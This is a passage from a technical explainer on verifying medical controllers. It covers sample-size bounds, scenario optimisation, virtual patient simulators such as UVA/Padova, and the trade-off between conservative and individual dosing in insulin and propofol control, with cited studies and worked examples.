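No clinical trial enrols three million people, so very low failure rates have to be shown by simulation or proof. *SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) describes a verification tool that speeds up the simulation of rare events. The tool copies simulated runs that come close to failure, drops those that don't, and corrects the final estimate for the copying. In a collision-avoidance problem with a failure probability of one in ten million, this took 8.3 seconds, compared with 4,200 seconds for ordinary sampling. The method works only with virtual patients, because it copies runs partway through, which is impossible with a real patient.

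### When some patients fail

Real tests usually contain a few failures. The standard method for this case is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. If $k$ of $N$ patients fail, the upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\,p^{\,i}(1-p)^{N-i} \;=\; \beta.$$

The left-hand side is the probability of $k$ or fewer failures. If the failure rate were above the limit, this probability would be below $\beta$. With $k=0$, the equation reduces to the zero-failure bound.

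| Failures | Upper limit with 300 patients | Patients needed to claim 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |

All figures are for 95% confidence. The more familiar interval from the normal distribution is unsafe here because its width is zero after a test without failures. A test of six patients with no failures would therefore appear to prove that the controller never fails.

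When testers choose the sample size before they have any idea of the failure rate, they can use the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound, as Quansah and Bonnah do. Whatever the true rate is, the bound gives a number of patients large enough to keep the observed rate within a chosen distance of it, at a chosen confidence level. For a distance of one percentage point at 95% confidence, that number is 18,445, more than 60 times as many as the zero-failure bound requires to show that the failure rate is at most 1%.

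### Controllers tuned on the sample

These calculations assume that the controller was fixed before the tester drew the sample. Designers often instead adjust a controller until every patient in the sample is safe. Suppose they try ten controllers on the same 299 patients, and each controller fails for just over 1% of the population, but for different people. Each controller has about a 5% chance of showing no failures in the sample. The chance that at least one shows none is about 40%, and the designers will choose that one.

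For a short list of candidates, the remedy is to divide $\beta$ by the number of candidates. Ten candidates then require 528 safe patients instead of 299, and a thousand require 986. But most controllers have settings that can take any value in a range, so the list of candidates is infinite.

Scenario optimisation, the method that Campi and colleagues describe, deals with this case. The designer draws $N$ patients, called scenarios, and computes the best controller that is safe for all of them. If the controller has $d$ adjustable numbers, its failure rate in the population is at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\beta$, where

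$$\beta \;=\; \sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\,\varepsilon^{i}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

This is the Clopper–Pearson equation with $d-1$ failures. The common PID controller has three adjustable numbers, called gains, that weight the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Tuning all three on the sample raises the number of patients required for a 1% failure rate from 299 to 628, the same as for a fixed controller with two failures.

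The reason is that at most $d$ of the sampled patients determine the best setting. The designer could remove any of the others and get the same controller, so they still provide something like an independent test. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out that the sample size depends only on the accuracy, the confidence level and the number of optimisation variables, whatever the distribution of patients, so the number of parameters in the patient model does not affect it.

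The formula requires a convex problem, so for each patient, any blend of two safe settings must also be safe. This may not hold for an insulin controller, because glucose depends nonlinearly on the gains.

Flexible controllers are also prone to overfitting. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, apply scenario methods to policies (decision rules) that must work in many environments. They warn that policies with unlimited memory do best on the sampled environments but worse on new ones, and that the guarantee may also be weaker. An insulin controller with enough memory could learn to recognise each sampled patient from the first hour of readings, then treat a new patient as if they were the sampled patient they most resembled.

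Another approach, *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020), penalises complexity directly. It trains robots on example environments and chooses the controller with the best guaranteed performance after this penalty. Training on 1,000 simulated obstacle courses gave a guarantee that a small drone would get through at least 88.6% of new courses on average. The real drone then got through 18 of 20, which agrees with the guarantee, although 20 flights alone would support a success rate of only about 72%.

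The simplest solution is to tune the controller on a training set of patients and then test it once on a separate verification set. The zero-failure bound applies to the verification set however the controller was designed, and doesn't require convexity or a limit on the number of settings. However, the designer can't use the verification patients to improve the controller. If the designer changes the controller after a bad result, the next test requires new patients.

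### When each patient is only partly known

So far, the tester could see whether each patient was safe, but often the outcome also depends on chance events such as meals and sensor errors. Each patient then has some probability of a safe day, which the tester can only estimate from a limited number of days. The tester is therefore uncertain about both the population and each patient in the sample.

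Schnitzer and colleagues combined the two layers in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*. Their examples are not medical, but an environment plays the same role as a patient, with hidden parameters from an unknown distribution. In most of their experiments they drew 600 environments and used half for training and half for verification. The guarantee then takes three steps:

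1. From up to a million simulated runs in each verification environment, they estimate the probability of every possible transition between states and put an interval around each estimate.
2. They calculate the policy's worst performance over all values in the intervals. This gives a lower limit on its performance in that environment, which is correct with a probability of at least 99.99%.
3. They take the smallest of the 300 limits as the guaranteed performance, and allow for a few of the limits being wrong when they calculate the risk that a new environment falls below it.

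For a drone that has to reach a target without hitting obstacles, the guaranteed success probability was 0.71. With 99% confidence, at most 2.7% of new environments would have a lower success probability. If the performance in each environment were known exactly, the zero-failure bound would be 1.5%, so the second layer nearly doubles the bound. Of 1,000 new environments, only 0.3% fell below 0.71. The researchers could guarantee better performance by ignoring the worst five or ten environments, but this raised the bound on the risk to 5.2% or 7.5%, respectively.

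Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, describe a newer method that needs no model of the environment. It calculates the lower limits directly from the outcomes of the runs, using the Clopper–Pearson method if each run simply succeeds or fails, and then counts the environments whose limit is below the required performance. The 2024 method divides its permitted error among all unknown transitions, so its guarantees loosen as the model grows. In a small navigation problem, the new guarantees were tighter for the same data. In a larger version, the old guarantees became much looser, while the new ones stayed close to the measured performance. The new method also works for simulated walking and running robots, whose states vary continuously, but it still assumes that new environments come from the same distribution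 as the sample.

The 2026 paper distinguishes guarantees on average performance in a new environment from guarantees on the outcome of a single run there. It gives medical decisions as an example where the second kind is needed, because even one failure may be unacceptable. Single-run guarantees can use only one run from each sampled environment, since repeated runs in the same environment are not independent.

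The same mistake is easy to make with patients. In the hypothetical population of Ada, Ben and Cleo, one person in 200 is like Cleo and becomes hypoglycaemic under the bedtime controller. Suppose a tester simulates 300 random patients for 1,000 nights each. There is a 22% chance that none of them is like Cleo, in which case all 300,000 nights are safe. A tester who treats the nights as independent would then claim a failure rate of at most one in 100,000, when the true rate is one in 200. Testing 300 patients only supports a claim that the rate is at most 1%.

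### An insulin controller that narrowly missed its target

*Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (Shmarov, Bartocci and colleagues, 2019) applies statistical guarantees to insulin dosing. The researchers' program searches for a PID controller that keeps a virtual patient safe for 24 hours with a probability of at least 0.95. The patient is safe if glucose stays between 72 and 288 mg/dL all day and within 4.5 mg/dL of the 110 mg/dL target during the last half hour. The researchers set a generous upper limit because they consider brief high glucose after meals tolerable.

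The program alternates between two steps. It first tests many candidate settings with a fast, approximate simulation and picks the best one. It then checks this candidate with a slower solver that tracks its numerical errors, and calculates a 99% confidence interval for the probability of a safe day. This second step guards against misleading samples and inaccurate simulation.

| Gains in use | 99% interval for the probability of a safe day |
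|---|---|
| Current error only | 0.938 to 0.988 |
| Current and accumulated error | 0.939 to 0.989 |
| All three | 0.942 to 0.992 |

None of the controllers met the target, because every interval starts below 0.95. The best controller may still be good enough. The researchers fixed the width of the interval at 0.05, so only a controller with an estimated probability of at least 0.975 could pass, and the estimate for the best one was about 0.967. Roughly twice as many simulations would narrow the interval enough to certify it, if the estimate stayed the same. The whole search had already taken 35 hours on a 32-core computer.

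This is also not a guarantee for a share of patients. The patient's physiological parameters were the same in every simulation, and only the meals and the sensor noise varied. A probability of 0.95 therefore means that this one virtual patient would have a safe day at least 19 times out of 20. To make a claim about a population, the researchers would also have had to draw new physiological parameters for each simulation. The meals varied little, with standard deviations of 10 grams of carbohydrate in size and 10 minutes in the time between them.

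### Where virtual patients come from

Such parameters usually come from UVA/Padova, a simulator named after the universities of Virginia and Padua that the FDA accepts in place of some animal tests. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* describes how the simulator's developers created the first version in 2008. They generated 100 virtual adults by drawing sets of parameters at random from a joint distribution, which describes how often different combinations of values occur. They then used higher or lower values for insulin sensitivity to generate 100 adolescents and 100 children. Unlike a parameter box, a joint distribution can make combinations that are rare in real people correspondingly rare in the virtual population.

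The FDA accepted the simulator in the same year. According to *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec*, the acceptance covers preclinical tests of certain insulin treatments, including the artificial pancreas. Preclinical tests come before trials in people, so a good result in the simulator can help justify a human trial but doesn't replace it.

Many studies use far fewer than 300 virtual patients. The distributed version of the simulator has ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children, according to *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems*. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, which presents a recent controller, uses 20 of these 30. Even if 20 randomly chosen patients were all safe, the bound on the failure rate would be 14%. Every copy of the simulator has the same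 30 patients, so these 20 are not a fresh sample, and they cannot serve as an independent verification set if designers have tuned their controllers on them.

Drawing more virtual patients solves the problem of small samples only for the simulator's distribution. The simulator's 2008 version underestimated hypoglycaemia, so in 2013 its developers made insulin act more strongly at low glucose and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. A tester in 2010 could have run three million virtual patients and obtained a bound of one in a million for hypoglycaemia, which would have been correct for the simulator but possibly far too low for real patients. Neither version varied insulin sensitivity over the day, so the same meal had the same effect at breakfast and at dinner. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports that the 2017 version added this variation.

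Readers also can't tell from the number of virtual patients how many people the developers measured. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* reports that the 99 virtual patients in another simulator, from Oregon Health & Science University, come from data on 20 real people.

Measuring 20 people reveals little about rare patients. Suppose the logarithm of insulin sensitivity follows a normal distribution, and a distribution fitted to 20 people puts 0.5% of the population above the level at which a controller becomes dangerous. At 95% confidence, 20 measurements cannot rule out a standard deviation 37% larger than the estimate. With that standard deviation and the same mean, about 3% of the population would be above the dangerous level, six times as many. This assumes that the normal distribution is the right shape, which 20 measurements can't confirm in the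 tails. Simulating a million virtual patients from the fitted distribution would only reproduce the 0.5% figure more precisely, so researchers have to measure more people to reduce the uncertainty.

### What the figure leaves out about one patient

A population guarantee can be correct even when the treatment always fails for some group of patients. The bedtime controller fails for at most 1% of the population, but it always fails for Cleo. The same guarantee would hold if everyone had a 0.5% chance of failure, and a patient who hears only the overall figure can't tell which is the case. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* notes that accepting a share of failures can be undesirable in some safety-critical applications where the scenario approach might otherwise be used.

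A stronger guarantee would hold for each patient, given everything the doctor knows about them. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) shows how hard this is without assumptions about the population. The paper studies predictions rather than doses. For example, a doctor might use a method that predicts a correct range for 95% of patients, and tell a patient that a drug will lower their blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg. The ranges could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are correct for more than 95% of the others.

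Earlier work had shown that the strictest version of the individual guarantee is useless in practice. It requires the range to be correct with 95% probability for patients with any given combination of characteristics, in any population. If the characteristics vary continuously, the expected width of the range is infinite for almost every patient. This is because the data contain nobody with exactly the same characteristics as the next patient, who could, without further assumptions, respond quite differently from similar patients.

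Barber and colleagues therefore examine a weaker requirement, in which the ranges must be correct for 95% of every subgroup that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population. One way to keep the error rate in each of these subgroups at or below $\alpha$ is to keep the overall rate at or below $\alpha\delta$, because every error in a subgroup is also an error in the population. For 95% accuracy in every subgroup of at least 10%, this method needs ranges that are correct for 99.5% of all patients, which can make them very wide. The paper's main theorem is that no method that works for every population can do essentially better.

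The same arithmetic applies to controllers. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1% in every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of the population, the overall rate must be at most 0.05%, which takes 5,990 safe patients instead of 299. For subgroups as small as Cleo's, it takes 59,914. A random sample of 300 people also has more than a 5% chance of missing any given group that makes up less than about 1% of the population. If treatment always fails in that group and never elsewhere, a test that misses the group will record no failures, and no analysis of the results can reveal the problem.

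Patients' bodies don't vary arbitrarily. In the Bergman model, the lowest glucose under the bedtime controller changes smoothly with insulin sensitivity, so tests on people slightly less sensitive than Cleo would give some warning about her. Assuming some regularity of this kind helps. Barber and colleagues cite methods that achieve individual guarantees for smooth distributions, though only in the limit of ever larger samples. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes a method that achieves them approximately if the prediction errors follow a mixture distribution. But these guarantees depend on their assumptions, and a population guarantee was attractive because it needed so few assumptions.

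### Guarantees for groups named in advance

It is more practical to choose the important subgroups before the test than to try to cover every possible one. Barber and colleagues show that this can work for predictions, for instance with groups of similar patients, but that it gets harder as the collection of groups becomes more complex. If the groups are few and separate, the zero-failure bound applies to each of them.

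The tester has to find enough patients in every group and divide $\beta$ between the groups so that all the claims hold together with 95% confidence. The numbers below are for a failure rate of at most 1% in each group.

| Groups | Safe patients per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 299 | 299 |
| Children, adolescents and adults | 408 | 1,224 |
| Every combination of ten yes-or-no characteristics | 988 | about 1 million |

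The number of patients needed per group rises slowly, but the number of groups doubles with each new characteristic. Small groups are also hard to recruit. A claim about a single group that makes up 0.5% of the population still requires 299 safe members, and finding them in the general population would mean screening about 60,000 people. Covering every subgroup of that size takes about as many people, but here only the 299 members would have to try the controller. Naming the group in advance reduces the work much more if the tester can recruit from it directly, for example through a specialist clinic.

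Virtual patients are easy to generate, and they can be grouped by region of the parameter space. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020) starts from a parameter distribution that the user provides. The method simulates a sample and records how far each run stays from violating the safety condition. It then fits a simple statistical model to predict this margin from the parameters, and uses separate simulations to find how large the model's errors can be. If the predicted margin is larger than the possible error everywhere in a region, that region counts as safe with the chosen probability. If the result is unclear, the method splits the region and tries again. For the bedtime controller, this could separate low insulin sensitivities from high ones and show that the failures are all at the upper end.

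Such a result helps Cleo only if her doctor knows her insulin sensitivity and can tell which region she is in. A guarantee for her age group doesn't solve the problem, because it averages over everyone in the group.

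## What does caution cost the patients who are treated?

A doctor who cannot tell Cleo from the other patients can still protect her by giving everyone less insulin. If the bedtime controller raised plasma insulin by 8 mU/L instead of 10, Cleo's glucose would not fall below 70 mg/dL overnight, but Ada and Ben, who were already safe, would lose a fifth of their extra insulin. Engineers call a design conservative when it gives up treatment benefit, or safety that it could have proved, to cover impossible or very rare cases. Some of this loss is avoidable because it comes from guarding against patients who don't exist or from imprecise proofs. The rest comes from giving the same dose to people who respond differently.

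### Combinations that no patient has

A parameter box includes patients whose values are all extreme at once, whether or not such people exist. With many parameters, almost the whole volume of the box lies towards its corners. The largest ellipsoid that fits inside a box with an even number $n$ of parameters fills the fraction

$$\frac{\pi^{n/2}}{2^n\,(n/2)!}$$

of its volume. For two parameters this is 79%. For 18, the number in the heart-surgery benchmark, it is about 3 ten-millionths.

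The fraction of the box's volume that lies outside the ellipsoid does not show how many patients are there. Suppose the 18 parameters are independent and normally distributed, and each interval extends three standard deviations to either side of the average. The box then contains 95% of patients and the ellipsoid only 4%. Most patients differ moderately from the average in several parameters, and with 18 parameters this is enough to put them outside the ellipsoid. Replacing the box with the ellipsoid would exclude about 91% of all patients. Cutting off the box's corners is safe only if data show that the parameters vary together in a way that leaves those corners empty.

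When the worst case lies in a part of the parameter range that contains no patients, guarding against it can leave patients with much less insulin than they could tolerate. *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas* (Villa-Tamayo, García-Jaramillo and colleagues, 2022) lists the parameters of ten virtual adults in a simple glucose model. A calculation from these values, not in the paper, gives the highest constant insulin rate at which each adult's glucose settles at 70 mg/dL or above without food. For the most vulnerable of the ten, that rate is 1.06 units per hour.

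A box that covers the full range of each parameter across the ten adults has a worst corner, which combines the lowest glucose production (adult 3), the fastest glucose removal (adult 6), the highest insulin sensitivity (adult 9) and the slowest insulin absorption (adult 4). The limit for a patient at this corner is 0.11 units per hour, about a tenth of what the most vulnerable of the ten tolerates. At that rate, all ten adults would settle above 260 mg/dL. The three adults with the highest insulin sensitivity are also among the four with the highest glucose production, and the box does not reflect this link. But ten virtual adults are too few to prove that nobody has the corner combination, so a designer would need much more data before raising the limit.

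### Imprecise proofs

Even when every patient in the box is real, the proof may overestimate the danger. For the bedtime controller, suppose again that insulin sensitivity ranges up to Ben's and glucose effectiveness ranges from 0.028 to 0.030. An exact calculation allows plasma insulin to rise by 10.7 mU/L. Simple interval arithmetic allows a rise of only 9.3 mU/L because it uses two different values of glucose effectiveness for the same patient (the dependency effect). A designer who relies on it must therefore withhold an eighth of the extra insulin from every patient.

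A comparison of controllers for propofol, a drug that keeps patients unconscious during surgery, shows the same effect in a realistic design. In *Robust PID control of propofol anaesthesia*, Gonzalez-Cava, Bagge Carlson and colleagues (2021) designed the controllers using 47 patient models identified from data on children. One controller had to work for all 47 models. Another had to work for every response inside a set of discs, one for each frequency, that enclosed the responses of all 47. The discs simplify the mathematics but also contain responses that none of the models has.

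Both controllers react about equally strongly to a sudden change, but the disc-based one corrects a lasting deviation only about half as strongly, with an integral time of 644 seconds instead of 314. Its design had to limit how much deeper the patient's unconsciousness could become after a disturbance. This limit was binding for responses in the discs, while the 47 models themselves stayed within it.

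Better mathematics can reduce this loss without new information about patients. For instance, Villa-Tamayo and colleagues rewrote their interval equations to reduce the dependency effect.

### One dose for different people

Gonzalez-Cava and colleagues also measured how much performance is lost by sharing a controller between patients, even when the analysis is precise. For each of the 47 models, they designed a separate PID controller and then the best possible linear controller of any complexity. The complex controllers performed only slightly better than the individual PID controllers. The shared controllers performed much worse than both, although they all gave clinically acceptable results in simulation. So a hospital would gain little from a more complex linear controller unless it also reduced its uncertainty about the patient.

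An invented example shows how this uncertainty limits a dose. Patients start at 150 mg/dL, so their glucose may fall by at most 80. The fall per unit of insulin has a median of 40 mg/dL and follows a log-normal distribution, which means that its logarithm is normally distributed. The standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.3. If the dose must be safe for patients up to $z$ standard deviations above the median, the largest one is

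$$u=\frac{80}{40\,e^{0.3z}}\ \text{units}.$$

| Safe for | Largest dose | Fall for the median patient | Fall for a patient three standard deviations above the median | Patients per 10,000 who go below 70 mg/dL | Patients per 10,000 who go below 54 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone up to three standard deviations | 0.81 units | 33 mg/dL | 80 mg/dL | 14 | 2 |
| 99% of patients | 1.00 units | 40 mg/dL | 98 mg/dL | 100 | 17 |
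| 95% of patients | 1.22 units | 49 mg/dL | 120 mg/dL | 500 | 121 |

The first row is a worst-case limit for a parameter range that ends at three standard deviations. About one patient in 740 is more sensitive than that. A log-normal distribution has no upper bound, so only a dose of zero is safe for every possible patient.

Every patient gets 50% more insulin in the last row than in the first. The median patient ends up at 101 mg/dL instead of 117. A patient three standard deviations above the median ends up at 30, a medical emergency, instead of 70. If sensitivity doesn't change from day to day, the 5% who go too low, like Cleo, are the same people every time.

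To protect the patients who respond most to insulin, the worst-case limit gives nearly everyone less than they could safely take, and the shortfall is largest for those who respond least. The median patient could safely take 2 units and gets 0.81. A patient three standard deviations below the median could take almost 5 units and gets the same 0.81, which lowers their glucose by only 13 mg/dL.

### A less cautious anaesthetic

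In *Design and clinical evaluation of robust PID control of propofol anesthesia*, van Heusden, Dumont and colleagues (2014) used one PID controller, adjusted only for body weight, in a trial on 102 children undergoing endoscopy. The children protected by caution also bore its drawbacks. An overdose of propofol can stop a child's breathing, but a slow start is unpleasant because the infusion hurts while the child is awake.

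The first design relied on models of only 14 children, so the researchers made it cautious. They then added 14 more models and retuned the controller to act faster.

| | Initial design and fine-tuning | Retuned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 31 | 71 |
| Median time to unconsciousness | 4.2 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Longest time to unconsciousness | 8.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |
| Children who needed help with breathing or a blocked airway | 1 (3%) | 10 (14%) |

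The last row suggests that speeding up anaesthesia made it somewhat less safe, but the evidence is weak. If 11 such children were spread over the two groups by chance, the first group would include at most one of them about 9% of the time. The researchers didn't assign children to the groups at random, and the second group had longer procedures, with a median of 36 minutes against 20, which left more time for problems. Average overshoot into deep unconsciousness was no worse with the retuned controller.

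The drawback for less sensitive children is clearer. With the retuned controller, time to unconsciousness ranged from 1 minute 17 seconds to just over 6 minutes. Van Heusden and colleagues describe slow induction in less sensitive patients as the trade-off for a controller that is safe for the population.

The early caution also proved justified. On the original 14 models, the first controller would have stayed stable even if the most critical patient had responded four times as strongly as expected. When the researchers recalculated this margin with all 28 models, it fell to 2.1, because the additional children differed more from the first 14 than a designer could have known.

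A cautious controller may still improve on dosing by hand. *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children* cites an earlier trial with 42 patients aged 7 to 14. Those under automatic control spent more time at the intended depth of anaesthesia than those whose doses staff adjusted manually.

### Is it fair to endanger a few people to help many?

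Philosophers discuss choices like the one between 0.81 and 1.22 units as questions of statistical and identified risk. A statistical victim is someone who will be harmed but whom nobody can name in advance.

The *ex ante* argument for the larger dose is based on each patient's prospects before treatment. Nobody knows who is sensitive, so all 10,000 patients face the same 5% risk of low glucose and the same chance of better control. If the exchange is good for each of them, each has a reason to accept it. A utilitarian could also support the larger dose by adding up the benefits, if 9,500 small improvements are worth more than the harm to 500 people.

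The case for the smaller dose rests on what actually happens to people (the *ex post* view). The larger dose benefits some people and harms others. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, describes a prominent objection to utilitarianism, which is that it treats everyone's benefits and burdens as if they all belonged to one entity. A patient whose glucose drops to 30 mg/dL does not benefit from thousands of others being 16 mg/dL closer to normal.

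A further argument comes from contractualism, the theory that an action must be justifiable to each person it affects. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* argues that the interests of people who definitely exist take priority over those of people who may not exist. If 10,000 patients are treated at 1.22 units, a designer can be practically certain that hundreds will get too much insulin, even without knowing which ones. If a clinic treats 100 patients at 0.81 units, there is only a 13% chance that the dose is too large for any of them. On this argument, the designer seems to owe more to the hundreds than to a patient who probably doesn't exist.

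Francis objects that the *ex ante* view gives identified victims too much priority over statistical ones, and that the *ex post* view itself fails to respect the separateness of persons. The paper examines partial aggregation, the principle that many somewhat smaller harms can outweigh a serious one, but no number of trivial harms can.

If partial aggregation is right, the choice of dose depends on how serious under-treatment is. Spending one night at 117 mg/dL instead of 101 is trivial, so avoiding it cannot justify an emergency for anyone. Years of high glucose do lasting harm, so the under-treated majority then has a serious complaint too. This makes a strict worst-case limit easier to defend for a single dose or a short operation than for lifelong treatment.

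### Measuring the patient first

The conflict eases if the doctor can find out which patients are sensitive. Suppose a test reduces the uncertainty about each patient's response from 0.3 to 0.1 on the logarithmic scale. The doctor can then base each dose on the test result and still keep it safe for responses up to three standard deviations above the measured one. A patient with a measured response of 40 mg/dL per unit gets 1.48 units, which is more than any of the common limits allows. A patient who measures 80 gets 0.74 units, which is less than even the strictest limit allows.

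A patient's response can change after it has been measured. Villa-Tamayo and colleagues cite estimates that insulin absorption varies by 10 to 30% within one person, compared with 20 to 50% between people. A safe dose has to allow for the variation within the patient, even if the doctor knows the patient's average response perfectly.

Sometimes a simple characteristic already narrows the range. In the 2014 trial, children aged 6 to 10 took a median of 4.38 minutes to lose consciousness, compared with 3.18 minutes for older ones. van Heusden, Soltesz and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing robust PID control of propofol anesthesia for children*, therefore designed a controller from 19 models of the younger children alone. They also replaced body weight $w$ in the dose calculation with

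$$w_{\text{scaled}} = 70\left(\frac{w}{70}\right)^{0.75}\ \text{kg}.$$

Young children need more propofol per kilogram, so the formula doses a 28 kg child as if they weighed 35 kg, about a quarter more. In 16 new patients, the median time fell to 3.7 minutes and nobody took longer than five minutes, whereas over a quarter of the younger children had taken longer than that before. The estimated improvement was 1.22 minutes (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 1.83).

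Some of this improvement may have other causes. The children in the newer study received twice the initial dose of remifentanil, a painkiller that strengthens the effect of propofol, and more than three times the subsequent infusion rate. They also didn't need to keep breathing on their own during surgery, so the designers could accept deeper anaesthesia. Van Heusden and colleagues note that the sample was small and they hadn't designed the study to test the difference.

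### A separate model for each person with diabetes

Insulin pumps and glucose sensors produce enough data to go further and fit a model to each patient. Kushner, Bortz and colleagues, in *A Data-Driven Approach to Artificial Pancreas Verification and Synthesis*, did this with records from 50 people over 40 nights each. Instead of physiological equations, they used simple formulas that predict a range. For one patient, glucose an hour from now is

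$$0.62\,G_{\text{now}} + 0.58\,G_{\text{1 h ago}} - 16.08\,I_{\text{1 h ago}}$$

plus an error between −28 and +28 mg/dL. Here $G$ is glucose and $I$ is insulin on board, the insulin already delivered that has yet to act. Several such formulas with different delays apply at once, and the final prediction is the range on which they all agree. It contained about 95% of the measured values.

The researchers then calculated the highest and lowest glucose these models allow over five hours under a PID controller, taken from published work that also underlies a commercial device. Doctors usually set the controller's main gain by dividing the patient's daily insulin dose by 135. With this rule, the analysis ruled out low glucose for only 2 of 44 patients. The researchers derived a new rule that also uses HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past months. With it, 82% of the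 patients stayed within bounds.

The safer settings raised the controller's gain. The new rule multiplies the gain by 1.6 for a patient with an HbA1c of 8% and by 3.4 for one at 6.5%, up to a fixed maximum. The higher gain was probably safer because it also makes the controller cut insulin more sharply when glucose drops.

The size of the improvement is doubtful. Under the old rule, the analysis predicts that patients spend only 15% of their time in range and 85% below 70 mg/dL, which would be disastrous for a device in clinical use. Kushner and colleagues point out that real devices have other safety features, such as switching off when they predict low glucose, and that clinical results suggest their analysis is too pessimistic. In another respect it may be too optimistic, because the models contain no data from the most dangerous nights, when a patient needed sugar to treat low glucose.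 Kushner and colleagues left those nights out because nobody had recorded the amounts of sugar.

### Adjusting the limit during treatment

Villa-Tamayo and colleagues narrow the range during treatment. Their controller predicts glucose with a model fitted to the patient, and a separate safety layer reduces the dose if insulin on board would exceed a limit. To set the limit, the layer varies the assumed speed of insulin absorption by 30% either way and calculates the highest and lowest resulting curves of insulin on board. It also compares predicted with measured glucose. If the difference suggests the patient is becoming more sensitive to insulin, the layer uses the lower curve as the limit. If sensitivity is falling, it permits more insulin, and it removes the limit when glucose is high and rising at an increasing rate.

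The researchers simulated ten virtual adults ten times each, for 36 hours with large meals. Insulin sensitivity and two other parameters rose and fell by 30% over the day.

| Limit on insulin on board | Time below 70 mg/dL | Time in range | Time above 180 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 83.8% | 2.4% |
| Always the middle curve | 5.8% | 61.9% | 32.5% |
| Adjusted to the patient's current state | 0% | 92.7% | 6.3% |

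The fixed limit was a poor tradeoff because it left patients above 180 mg/dL for a third of the time and still didn't prevent low glucose. The adjusted limit nearly did. Time with low glucose was typically 0%, although a few episodes still occurred. Real patients would be harder to predict, because the virtual patients followed the same type of equations that the controller used for its predictions, with parameters fitted to each patient.

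### Learning when people eat

Much of the uncertainty in glucose control comes from what patients do. In *Data-Driven Robust Control for Type 1 Diabetes Under Meal and Exercise Uncertainties*, Paoletti, Liu and colleagues (2017) use past data to learn ranges for meal times, meal sizes and physical activity. At each step, their controller chooses the insulin doses with the best worst-case result within these ranges over the next 150 minutes. It counts deviations below the glucose target twice as heavily as those above.

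To keep the ranges narrow, the researchers sorted 8,611 participants in a US nutrition survey into ten groups with similar eating habits. A virtual patient from a group that eats a large breakfast had blood glucose between 70 and 200 mg/dL over 93% of the time. The statistical guarantee behind the ranges was modest, allowing a 20% probability of failure at 80% confidence.

A harder test used irregular meals with a lot of carbohydrate.

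| Controller | Time below 70 mg/dL | Time from 70 to 200 mg/dL | Time above 200 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, with learned ranges | 3.1% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| Same model, no information about meals | 1.6% | 80.6% | 17.9% |
| Earlier robust design, as its developers reported | 0% | 83.1% | 16.9% |

The learned ranges improved overall control but doubled the time below 70 mg/dL compared with the second controller. A controller that expects a meal gives insulin early, and the insulin keeps working if the meal is late or small. Paoletti and colleagues consider the episodes minor because the lowest glucose averaged 69 mg/dL. The earlier design avoided low glucose but allowed more high glucose. All simulations used one virtual patient's physiology, so they cannot show how these effects would differ between more and less sensitive people. The ranges also ignore links between meals and exercise,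 which the researchers plan to include in future work.

Personalisation can also fail for the patients who need it most. *Online and personalised control of the Depth of hypnosis during induction* reports adequate anaesthesia control in 16 of 17 simulated patients. The one failure was a patient whose model responds to the drug only after a delay of 145 seconds. The researchers had already excluded three of the original 20 patients because the controllers designed for them responded too slowly to meet clinical standards, so the method worked for 80% of the full group.

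## What happens to patients the model does not describe?

Researchers sometimes leave out patients who cause a controller trouble. *In-silico evaluation of an artificial pancreas achieving automatic glycemic control* describes tests on nine of the ten virtual adults in the distributed version of the UVA/Padova simulator. The researchers excluded the tenth, Subject 09, because this patient's body was still suppressing its own glucose production six hours after a meal, which led to hypoglycaemia. They later had the controllers tested on 100 virtual adults. A clinic would still have to treat a real patient who responded like Subject 09.

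A patient is unmodelled if no parameter setting under consideration reproduces their response. One of their parameters may lie outside its range, or their body may do something the equations leave out. The sensor may also err in a way nobody foresaw, or the patient may behave unexpectedly.

A worst-case proof shows that glucose stays in range if the patient fits the model. It doesn't establish whether glucose stays in range for a patient who doesn't fit. A population guarantee based on real patients needs no model, so it covers unusual people too, provided they had the same chance as everyone else of being in the sample. Tests on virtual patients lack this advantage because every virtual patient obeys the simulator's equations.

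### Parameters outside their range

A patient just outside the parameter box may still be safe. The worst-case guarantee for the bedtime controller covers insulin sensitivities from 4 to 15, but for people with Ben's glucose effectiveness and basal glucose, the controller is safe up to 16, so one of them at 15.5 would be safe without being covered. Cleo, at 20, is outside the box and is not safe. The designer can widen the box to cover more people, but everyone then gets less insulin.

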